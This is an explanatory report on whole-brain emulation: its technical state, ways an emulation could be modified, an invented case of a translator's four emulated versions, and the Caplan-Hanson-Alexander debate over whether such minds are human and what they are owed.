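# Is a simulated or modified human emulation as human as an unmodified person, and what is it owed?

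## What is a whole-brain emulation, and how could one be modified?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Making one is popularly called "mind uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Philosophers and economists discuss the idea because a person who ran as software could be changed in ways that no living person can. An operator could copy her, run her at many times normal speed, or adjust what she wants. People disagree about whether she would then be as human as anyone else, and about what others would owe her. Much of that disagreement depends on how an emulation would work and which changes an operator could make.

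### From a brain to a program

An emulator makes a new computer behave like an old one, so it can run the old computer's software without anyone having to work out how the software works and rewrite it. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines emulators for brains and calls the result an "em". He says that building one would require cheap, fast parallel computers; a scan of one brain, fine enough to show which cells of which type connect where; and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. None of these is good enough yet, but he guesses that all of them could be within about a century.

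With present methods, the scan destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Electron microscopy reveals little about the chemistry that determines how strongly a signal passes, so modellers have to infer it from the recordings or the anatomy. Finally, they connect the model to a robotic or simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out its movements.

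A program could imitate a person without any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It would reproduce her style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation because it matches only the outputs, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the outputs through the same internal causes.

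They took that distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), an early roadmap for the field that also defines it formally. Let $x(t)$ be the brain's state at time $t$. A rule $f$ determines the next state from the present one and the input $I$, so $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$, and the output is $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A model with states $X$ and rule $F$ simulates the brain if, from a matching start, the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ when the model's states are paired one-to-one with the brain's. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until a strict match fails. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Under this standard, the emulation might make a different choice from the original, as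 long as the original could have made it too.

An emulation copies what philosophers call a system's functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, regardless of what they are made of. The material itself, such as living neurons or computer chips, is called the substrate.

The copying has to stop at some level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven. At level 1, a program represents whole mental abilities and contains no neurons. Level 4 has individual neurons, each reduced to a unit that fires when its input passes a threshold. Level 5 adds the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, level 6 the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals, level 7 proteins and gene activity, and so on down to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough,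 while two suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. These guesses assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level above the atoms, finer detail stops affecting what happens on larger scales. Computers have such a level, which is why an emulator of an old machine can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. If brains have no such level, whole-brain emulation will not work.

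Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that the builders don't need to understand much about how the brain works as a whole. They would need only a complete inventory of its parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. They could therefore build a working mind without knowing how it produces intelligence. If so, an owner who wanted to redesign one of the first emulations would not know where to start.

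### How far the work has got

Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small animals. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had about ten full connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. They could record roughly half of its neurons at once and had built models of its nervous system and body that reproduce a few basic behaviours. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or about 0.2 per cent of the brain. A human sample of similar size contained about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all these animals on ten dimensions, and no model did well on every one.

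In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats, and posts calling it an "upload" reached millions of people. Eon claims much less in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is a published level-4 model of about 140,000 neurons. Eon used a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain to steer ready-made controllers, which were trained to imitate a real fly's walk. Learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model did the walking and the brain model only switched it on.

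Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington tested how much such a video can prove. The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the group connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body, trained the link between them, and got a fly that walked. So a lifelike walk is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's fly was not a full copy.

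Two later preprints tested models without training them. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept every setting of an earlier model at its published value. Their fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, but only 18 per cent after they shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule that took a single number from the network. In tests with the wiring of two flies, Muñoz Arias found that the wiring alone could make the fly extend its feeding tube when it tasted sugar and resist a push on its leg. It never held the body upright, and the fly tipped over when it tried to use all six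 legs. Producing reflexes and command signals from wiring alone is a real achievement, but it still falls well short of emulating a fly, and human emulation remains hypothetical.

### Checking the copy

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely an emulation corresponds to the original person, and propose measuring it at several levels. Some tests would compare network activity, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, and how closely groups of cells fire in sync. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning, language and dexterity. A third kind would be personal, such as checking whether the emulation recalls particular events or keeps the original person's professional skills.

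An emulation should match the original person, so a high test score can count against it. If the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic too. The Carboncopies Foundation, where both Linssen and Koene work, applies the same principle to flies. Neurons in the model should fire in the same patterns as they do in the living animal, whether or not the fly finds its food.

Linssen and Koene admit that nobody has agreed on a standard set of tests or a pass mark, and they consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. Waking up as software might change what a person wants, so they suggest testing straight after the transfer. If the tracing software misses synapses, the emulation could also be changed by accident, losing memories much as an amnesiac does.

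### Ways to alter an emulation

Hanson assumes that emulations stay opaque, so an owner can only switch one on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed. These operations still allow quite a lot of alteration.

The owner can choose whom to scan. Hanson expects a competitive economy to copy mainly the few hundred most productive people, so a typical emulation would be as exceptional as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion. The resulting population would be unlike humanity even if nobody had edited a mind. Changing an emulation's speed takes only computing power. Copying can change an emulation's whole life. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each day the plumber wakes rested and splits into a thousand copies, each copy does one job, and only one copy continues to the next morning.

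Minds could also change gradually through selection and experience. An owner who kept copying whichever version was most in demand would probably end up with minds quite unlike the one originally scanned, as breeders did with dogs. The owner wouldn't need to know why one version outperformed another. Hanson also expects each em to grow less adaptable with age, as people do, and to need replacing after perhaps a century.

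Linssen and Koene envisage modifying an emulation with boosts that resemble today's drugs, by replacing every neuron of one type with a variant from a library, or by "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. People already have part of the knowledge needed to change simulated chemistry. An operator could start with findings from living people, such as the link between more available dopamine and better memory performance. Chemical changes are possible only if the emulation includes the relevant chemistry, and a level-4 model does not include dopamine.

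Editing a particular memory or motive is much harder, because someone has to find it first, and neuroscientists generally cannot tell what a pattern of spikes means. Minnick and colleagues tried editing a simulated fly's circuit for learning which smells to avoid, which biologists understand unusually well. They weakened certain synapses, as dopamine does during learning, and the fly avoided an odour it had previously approached. But the change spread to other odours, as it does in living flies. When they measured the circuit on its own, a second odour that shared three of its five input channels with the first took on 70 to 96 per cent of the weakening, and an odour that shared none still took on 13 to 28 per cent. Similarly, an operator who tried to make an emulated person love one job might also change her feelings about many other things.

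An operator could try to train an emulation to be eager without understanding how eagerness works. The operator could reward eager work, keep the copies that respond best, erase the others, and go back to a saved version whenever a trial goes wrong. This might produce an eager worker, but it would give the operator even less control over what else changed.

Removing a faculty crudely is simple by comparison, since a map of the cells is enough to delete them. Removing it while sparing everything else requires a good theory of the brain, because the effects of deleting cells are hard to predict. Minnick and colleagues silenced eleven types of cell in the fly's smell circuit. With the circuit intact, 68 per cent of the cells downstream responded to an odour. Silencing any one of ten types made almost no difference, while silencing the eleventh alone reduced the figure to 50 per cent. Adding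 up the separate effects predicts 40 per cent with all eleven silenced, but the actual figure was 3 per cent.

### Ines

From here on, this report uses one invented case. Ines, a translator, lets a company scan her brain. The company makes four versions of her, each built on the one before.

| Version | How she differs from the living Ines | What her makers had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Ines-0 | Only in substrate. She has Ines's memories, skills and bad moods. | The brain's parts and their local rules |
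| Ines-1 | She also runs faster and never tires. | For speed, nothing more; for tiredness, some brain chemistry |
| Ines-2 | She also loves her work and wants to obey. | How the brain produces motives, or else how to train and select copies |
| Ines-3 | She has also lost love for anyone, humour, and every thought unrelated to her task. | Which parts of a mind a translator can do without |

Ines-0 is a faithful emulation and the others are modified emulations. Whether Ines-0 is Ines herself or somebody new is a separate question. Ines-2's wish to obey is an engineered disposition, a lasting desire that someone else chose for her and produced by selection, editing or training. Ines-3 may be impossible to build as described, because a translator with no sense of humour will struggle with jokes, and other parts of the work may depend less obviously on the missing faculties.

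We need to define some moral terms before asking what anyone owes these four. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Smashing Ines's laptop may wrong Ines, but it cannot wrong the laptop. Consciousness is having any experience at all. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a being that saw colours but never minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. (Linssen and Koene use the word differently, taking sentience to mean reasoning.) A person, in the philosophical sense, is a being of any species with the self-awareness and reasoning that most people think give a being the strongest rights. A newborn baby is human but not yet a person in this sense, while an intelligent alien could be a person without being human. A claim is something that others owe to a particular being, so that they wrong that being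 by withholding it. If the company promised Ines-1 a free afternoon, she has a claim to it.

Linssen and Koene find no agreement on the moral status of an emulation, or on which capacity would determine it. They list capacities such as consciousness, a concept of oneself, and the ability to act on one's own motives. Some philosophers doubt that an emulation would experience anything. If they are right, Ines-0 could pass every test of fidelity without being sentient.

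## Where does the phrase "just as human as you or me" come from?

The phrase comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's June 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, a book by his colleague Robin Hanson. Caplan listed ten faults, the first being that Hanson promised to stay out of the philosophy of mind and then didn't. He wrote that Hanson tacitly accepted an extreme version of "Ems are just as human as you or me" and built the whole book on it. The quoted words are Caplan's own statement of an assumption he thought Hanson had made without admitting it. Hanson did not adopt the phrase when he replied.

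The two men argued about the book on their blogs all summer. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had already raised a related worry in May. The three disagreed about what emulations would be like, whether they would feel anything, and whether their lives would have any value, and they often argued about all three questions at once.

### Whose descendants?

Caplan offered two pieces of evidence for his charge. The first was that the book says little about biological people. He thought a writer who really had no view on whether emulations count as people would have split the pages evenly between the two groups. The second was Hanson's use of the word "descendants". Hanson tells readers early on to stop reading if they see no point in picturing the lives of their descendants, and then spends the book on emulations. Caplan replied that his descendants are the biological humans, and he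 believed almost everyone else would say the same.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson described these as complaints about language and emphasis. He used the usual words for people because he was applying the human sciences to emulations. He argued that a book would be unreadable if it kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans and a reminder that the author was making no philosophical claim. On emphasis, he expects the em era to last only a calendar year or two, though fast emulations would live through millennia in that time. He thinks very little would happen to biological people, so giving them half the pages would have made the book very short.

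Still unsatisfied, Caplan pointed out in a further reply to Hanson that, by the book's own account, biological people become fabulously rich almost overnight. He asked whether they would be happy, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion. He thought skipping such questions made sense if emulations are literally conscious, but not otherwise.

Hanson's defence works better for "people" than for "descendants". In an earlier exchange recorded by Caplan (2011), Hanson predicted a comfortable life for the "tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots", and bare subsistence for most creatures recognisably descended from us. That wording includes robots among humans. Caplan restated the same forecast, changing only who counts as human. In his version, humans will stay well off, while intelligent machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist.

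In *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson later compared readers who recoil from such a future to parents tempted to disown a child. He advised them to study the child's life closely first, and admitted that if they still wanted to disown it, he could not confidently call them wrong. The comparison assumes that the strange new people are already family, which Caplan had denied. Steve Fuller, who reviewed the book for an academic journal, also noticed this assumption, and wrote that Hanson's emulations do not seem to lose "their original humanity".

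In his response to Fuller, Hanson suggested why people might disagree about who belongs to the family. He said that only about half of people who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter regard the person who steps out as themselves, while nearly all who imagine stepping out regard the person who stepped in as themselves. He gave no source for these proportions. If he is right, an emulation would readily think of Caplan's generation as its own people, but most of that generation would not think of the emulation as one of theirs.

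So Caplan read Hanson's sympathies correctly, but most of the book doesn't depend on them. Hanson's predictions that emulations will form clans or want to retire require them to behave as people do, but not to feel anything or be accepted as relatives.

### Would employers copy docile people?

Caplan's sixth criticism was that emulations would not behave as people do. Hanson reasons by analogy that because emulations are copies of people, they will usually act as people usually do in the same situation. But he also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they would not pick the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In that case, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

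In July, Caplan (2016) explained the reasoning. He began by predicting that most people, and therefore most courts, would not regard emulations as human. Biological people would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and no law would stop them from keeping slaves. Caplan argued that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner doesn't know how much they can do. An owner who sets the quota too high ends up punishing people who were doing their best. With emulations, an owner could find out by making a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and noting what they achieved. The owner could then hold every later copy to that standard. Breeding for docility would prevent rebellion.

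Hanson had reported that Caplan said all emulations would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected him, saying that a large majority would probably be slaves in effect, with "little human personality".

Hanson replied with evidence about workers today. He and Caplan agreed that a competitive economy would look for the most productive minds, so the best guide is the most productive people alive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that the ones he knew were not remotely robot-like, and he asked Caplan to name any workers who were. He also looked at personality research and found, in *The Future of Slavery*, that psychologists class docility as part of passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new experience. Of these tendencies, only agreeableness goes with better work in most jobs.

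That post also surveyed the history of slavery, and Hanson concluded that slaves in complex jobs usually had some freedom and income because harsher control hurt their work. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the survey was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong and others open to challenge.

Caplan thought docility was obviously appealing because owners of docile slaves save the cost of frightening them. Caplan (2016) pointed out that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson answered that this saving could outweigh a worker's other qualities only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost. If they did, free workers would have a large advantage over slaves. Extreme docility would also be a disadvantage in any job that calls for initiative or persuasion.

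Caplan also argued that research on motivation is of little use here, because it covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and under threat of death they built a bomb quickly. This is decent evidence that terror can make people do complex work. It doesn't show that docile people do the best work, since Stalin chose those scientists for their physics and then frightened them, which left them with as much personality as before.

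Fast emulations would also be hard to supervise. Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented on Caplan's post, worked out that an owner who checked on them once a day would see them only once every three or four years as the emulations experience time. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, a setting where slavery did not work well.

Suppose Caplan is right about hiring, and the company in our example prefers a meeker translator to Ines. If it scans him and runs the scan unchanged, the result is a faithful emulation of a meek man. Choosing whom to scan can make emulations unlike the average person, but each one will still be like some real person. Hanson made a similar point about the past. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.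 To get workers unlike anyone who has ever lived, the company would have to breed or edit emulations, as it does with Ines-2.

The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Caplan first said that if employers copied robot-like people and kept them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* that many of his forecasts concern such things as low wages, traffic and the size of cities, which depend little on temperament. At his suggestion, Caplan checked five random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. Hanson went through Caplan's 23 extracts, set aside four where he thought Caplan had misread him or given no verdict, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 arose because Caplan took emulations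 to be robot-like, such as his claims that they would never disagree with one another and that only disappointing their masters would upset them. Without those six, the figure drops to about 31 per cent. The sample is tiny and Hanson was judging his own book, but the result suggests that human-like character matters to about a third of these forecasts.

### Alexander's spectrum

Alexander worried less about whom employers would scan than about what they would do afterwards. In *Book Review*, he imagined a spectrum from the present human world to what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Land. In that economy, algorithms run the banks and companies, and the companies make goods only for one another. The economy grows, and might even colonise other planets, but nobody is left to benefit from it.

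Emulations with leisure time are a little way along the spectrum, those without it are further along, and workers with altered minds are further still. Hanson allows in his book that many productive emulations might accept a change that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander expected this to happen about ten minutes into the em era, since he could already do much the same to a living patient with a high dose of an antidepressant.

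Alexander then added stimulants. Today's drugs cause addiction and damage health, but an emulation has no body to harm, and its owner can restore a damaged mind from a backup. An operator could also apply the effect to only one part of the brain. A worker who started thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract would get a larger dose. Finally, an employer could control each worker's reward centre, which Alexander thought a more abject condition than slavery. Such workers would never have, or want, a thought about anything except their task. He expected employers to drug and cut emulations until they were "effectively inhuman" and unable to fall in love. These workers resemble Ines-3, and Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between a world full of them and the Ascended Economy.

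In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful human traits are. Behaviours and parts of the mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer who wants better workers should usually try to repair and reuse these traits before removing them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Mind wandering takes time from the present task, but it also lets people look for unnoticed problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. Hanson thought Alexander himself was a good example. He worked full time as a psychiatrist, also wrote long, careful essays, and would probably not produce much more if a drug made him forget sex and stopped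 his mind from wandering.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work, and that rest restores about 1 per cent per minute. Ten minutes of work therefore need about one minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of the working day should go on breaks. But this protects emulations less than it seems to, because Hanson also describes a way to avoid giving them rest. As with his plumber, the employer copies a rested mind. A hospital could save an emulated surgeon as she wakes from one night's sleep, run a copy until it tired, then delete it and start another, so her copies would still need rest but almost none would get any.

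Copying can't replace a wandering mind in the same way, because the wandering has to happen during the work. Wandering matters less in a narrow job, though, and Hanson offered plausible reasons but no measurements to support his claims about wandering thoughts and love. Much depends on whether an operator could remove a trait and keep what is useful about it. Alexander assumes this is possible when he imagines a stimulant that acts on only one brain region. Minnick and colleagues had trouble editing a simulated fly, which suggests that early attempts would fail. But as Alexander pointed out, an operator with thousands of copies to experiment on would learn. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era, when he could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive, and he offered no assurances about the long term.

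### Behaviour, experience and value

These disagreements are mostly empirical, though nobody can yet run the experiments. Someone who had emulations could give the same job to docile and stubborn ones and compare the results. They could suppress mind-wandering in half the copies of one engineer and see which half designed the better bridge. They could also use personality tests to see whether a population bred for obedience had "little human personality" left. Until then, the best evidence comes from living workers. It supports Hanson on selection for most skilled jobs, but is much less informative about what editing could achieve.

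Neither these experiments nor the tests of fidelity would reveal whether emulations feel anything. Hanson recalled that when he showed Caplan an early draft, Caplan's main concern was that it paid too little attention to humans, since he didn't think robots could be conscious. In 2011 Caplan had compared robots without mental states to his toaster, which does not really "eat" bread. In 2016 he wrote that emulations would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and that if so his forecast of mass slavery was a great outcome, because biological people would be rich and safe. This is consistent with his plan to drive emulations with threats of pain, because if an emulation does whatever the frightened original would have done, the threat works whether or not anyone feels the fear. Anyone who accepts Caplan's forecast but rejects his view of consciousness has to regard the same future as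 a catastrophe.

Another reader suggested that engineers would remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied in a comment on Caplan's review that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be cut out while the rest kept working. His answer is about what engineers could build and leaves open whether an unmodified emulation would experience anything.

Alexander raised doubts about consciousness only for the most heavily altered workers, and not because of what an emulation is made of. He said he wasn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious when they did nothing interesting with their consciousness. That remark confuses having experience with having an experience worth having, since a mind that thought about nothing except contracts might still suffer. Hanson accused Alexander of seeing no humanity, consciousness or value in people who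 focus on their work, although Alexander had been describing people who could not think about anything but work.

Alexander conceded more about value than Hanson's reply suggests. He admitted that if everyone in the em era were happy to work eighteen hours a day, it would be hard to object on utilitarian grounds, which count only welfare. His remaining objection, which better data on productivity would not answer, was that people may defend their own values even when they know those values are local and arbitrary.

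To find out what Hanson himself valued, Caplan (2016) asked him to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson protested that he was an expert on facts, not values, but then gave the Earth as it is a 2, the age of em as the book describes it a 5, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within one year of calendar time a 4.9.

Hanson changed the scale and the first question before giving these numbers. He said he could not interpret "hell" without knowing how many people suffered it and for how long, so he took 0 as the worst case for the entire future and 10 as the best. His 2 rates a future in which people never build emulations or any other AI and eventually die out naturally, rather than the Earth today. The 5 is higher because he thought a civilisation that reached the em stage would have a decent chance of lasting longer. The 4.9 is for the same future if biological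 humans die out a year later.

Caplan (2016) was appalled that Hanson treated human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. He called extinction the worst thing that could happen, and said even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the total value of the future is enormous. By Hanson's numbers, though, extinction still cancels only a thirtieth of what the world gains by reaching the em stage. He added that Caplan seemed to reserve consciousness and moral value for creatures made of many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen).

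They also disagreed about the risk. Caplan expected emulations to be docile, so he was not worried. After a public debate that October, Caplan's *Against Robotic Panic* reported that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation at 30 per cent. Hanson commented on the post that he had meant 30 per cent at most. The quarrel over 4.9 depends on whether emulations have lives that count, so agreeing on that number would not have settled it. If emulations feel nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the future that Hanson rated so highly. Caplan believed that they would feel nothing, and he never said whether his answer would change if he were wrong.

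## In what senses of the word could an emulation be human?

Caplan and Hanson could have agreed on every fact about emulations and still disagreed about whether to call them human, because the word has several meanings. A biologist may use it to mean a species, and a philosopher may use it to mean a kind of animal. Other people use it to mean a set of typical traits, a kind of mind, or our successors. An emulation is human in some of these five senses but not in others.

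### Species and animals

If being human means belonging to *Homo sapiens*, we need to know what makes an organism a member. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in "On Human Nature" (1986) that membership can't be defined by a list of features that all humans and only humans have. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, sets out Hull's reasons. Members of a species vary, so it is unlikely that every human shares a feature that no other creature has. Even if we found one, it would be a temporary accident of evolution, and a baby born without it would still be human. Requiring only enough features from the list doesn't help, because taxonomists who tried to sort organisms purely by similarity found that they could divide them into species in indefinitely many ways.

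Biologists therefore usually define a species by how its members are related. One common definition groups populations that breed with each other and not with outsiders. Cladists, who classify organisms by the branches of the evolutionary tree, say a new species begins only when a branch splits. Hull thought of a species as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants joined by reproduction. According to *David Hull's philosophy*, an essay by one of his co-authors, he regarded each species as a single historical thing rather than a class of similar things. A species is like a family tree in this respect, since Ines belongs to hers because of who her parents were, however little she resembles them. A creature from another planet that happened to match her gene for gene would not belong to *Homo sapiens*.

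Ines-0 came from a scanner. She has no parents or genes, and she can't breed with anyone. By all these definitions, the four versions fall outside the species, and the company's changes to the later ones make no difference. A clone of Ines would belong to the species, since it would grow from one of her living cells. The living Ines would also still belong to *Homo sapiens* if the company had drugged and operated on her until her mind resembled Ines-3's.

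A human being is also an animal, with a living body that eats and grows old. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues that each of us is such an animal. He reasons that a human animal is sitting in your chair and thinking, and that you are the only thinking being there, so you are that animal. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that there are no human animals, that human animals can't think, or that there are at least two thinkers in your chair. Olson finds all three hard to believe. *Animalism and Personal Identity* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2021) points out that if he is right, none of us could outlive our animal by uploading, though that is a question about survival rather than about whether the emulation is human.

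Olson assumes that no animal could be even partly inorganic. He thinks that if a surgeon replaces someone's leg with a metal one, the animal gets smaller and has something attached to it. A program running on chips is therefore not an animal, and all four versions of Ines fail this test too.

A body could also count as human by biology but not by ancestry. Suppose the company had made synthetic DNA, grown a body from it in a tank, and shaped its brain to match Ines's. The result would be a living human body with no mother or father. Olson could accept it as a human animal, but a biologist who defines species by descent might not count it as *Homo sapiens*.

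Olson's version of animalism doesn't require all persons to be animals. He doubts that the idea of a person rules out inorganic ones, so Ines-0 could be a person without being a human animal.

Neither sense lets us rank individuals by how human they are. There may have been unclear cases among our distant ancestors, but Ines is no more a member of her species, and no more an animal, than her brother is. In these senses, "as human as you or me" can only mean "human, as you and I are", and Ines-0 is not human.

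### What humans are usually like

When people say that it is only human to get bored, they mean that boredom is typical of us. Machery tries to give this way of talking a scientific basis. He accepts Hull's argument that there is no human essence, meaning no set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. Most philosophers of biology accept it too, according to a review of Maria Kronfeldner's *What's Left of Human Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Machery instead defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved, so describing it is like writing a bird's entry in a field guide.

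Walking on two legs, being startled by sudden noises and being able to speak all belong in the entry. The belief that water is wet doesn't, although nearly everyone holds it, because each of us learns it from experience. Machery allows that evolution gave us the senses we need to learn it. But the belief itself isn't a modified version of an older trait, whereas human shame probably developed from an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and the other great apes had.

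A person doesn't need any particular trait in the entry to be human. Someone with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may not be startled by noises but is still human, and many other animals are startled by them. Machery also says that human nature can change, and that there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to it.

Although he was describing a population, not offering a test for individuals, we can still ask how much of the description fits each version of Ines. Ines-0 has no legs unless someone gives her a robotic or simulated body, but nearly all the psychological entries fit her. She also has these traits for the right reason, because evolution gave Ines traits such as jumping at a loud bang, and the scan copied them to Ines-0.

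Ines-1 doesn't get tired, so she lacks a trait that nearly all humans share. Ines-2's wish to obey is harder to classify. Many people like to please others, but she has this wish because the company wanted her to. If the company got it by breeding from the most obedient copies, the wish would be a product of selection, but not of the selection that shaped our species. Ines-3 has lost love and humour, so she fits the description much less well.

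There is no agreed way to weigh these traits against each other, such as humour against fatigue. Counting them may also be the wrong approach. Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, rejects sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that don't, and proposes an account based on how traits cluster. If we apply that idea to Ines-2, she may be stranger than a count suggests. Long hours, obedience and delight are each familiar in humans, but people who work endlessly under orders seldom delight in it. Some philosophers would reject both approaches. Philosophers disagree even about whether "human nature" refers to anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*.

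This sense allows comparisons, but the results are odd. If "as human as" meant "as typical as", some emulations would be more human than some living people. For example, a living person who has never spoken and feels no fear might fit the field guide less well than Ines-0 does.

### How the mind works

We can call a mind human if it is organised the way human minds are. A faithful emulation has, by definition, the same functional organisation as the brain it copies, so Ines-0 is human in this sense.

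In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) suggests that a simulated brain needs only to be "humanlike", which means matching a way that some human being might have been. He is answering Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had asked how precisely a simulation must reproduce the timing of real neurons. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Chalmers tolerates errors no larger than the brain's own noise, but he doesn't require a match with one particular person.

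Chalmers's standard is useful for edited minds, though he wasn't writing about them. Running Ines-1 faster doesn't change the pattern of causes in her mind if every part speeds up equally. Removing her tiredness does change it, since no human brain can work indefinitely. Whether Ines-2 falls within the human range depends on how the company made her. If her wish to obey is no stronger than some possible very devoted person's, a human could have been like her, even if none ever was. If she feels joy at any order from anyone, she is probably outside the range. Ines-3 has lost several faculties at once. Losing one might leave her within the range, since brain injuries take faculties from living people too, but it is hard to imagine a human who had lost everything except the ability to translate.

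Typical human traits and human organisation often occur together, but not always. The diary model described earlier might display Ines's wit and warmth without working as her mind does. An alien whose mind happened to be organised like ours would have a human mind in the organisational sense, even though it was not a product of our evolution.

Some philosophers will object that simulating a thing doesn't produce one. In the Prospect interview *Where simulation ends and reality begins*, Chalmers agrees that a virtual cat isn't a flesh-and-blood cat but maintains that it is a real virtual cat. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, replies that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger.

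Champagne's point works well for tigers, because being a tiger requires a body, but not for calculators, because a calculator on a screen does add and so is a calculator. An emulated human is like the tiger if "human" means an animal, and like the calculator if it means a mind organised in a certain way. Whether such a mind has any experience is a separate question.

### Heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to inherit our culture instead of our genes and to outgrow us, and he hoped we would be proud when they called themselves our descendants.

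Hull's work makes this idea more plausible by extending the notion of a lineage from organisms to other things, including scientific theories. *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages* examines his claim that theories belong to "conceptual lineages", in which later ideas descend from earlier ones. If theories can have descendants, so can minds that people copy. All four versions of Ines would then descend from her and, through her, from everyone who shaped her language and habits. Ines-3 has the same ancestors as the others, though she has kept less of what she inherited.

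In their quarrel over "descendants", Caplan meant descent by reproduction and Hanson included descent by copying, so each could be right in his own sense. But descending from something doesn't make you another example of it. French, for instance, descends from Latin but is a different language. Moravec also counts robots that weren't modelled on a human brain as heirs, so being an heir can't be what would make Ines-0 more human than those robots.

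### If we were simulated ourselves

In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that we can't rule out that we are living in a computer simulation. If we are, have we been wrong to call ourselves human?

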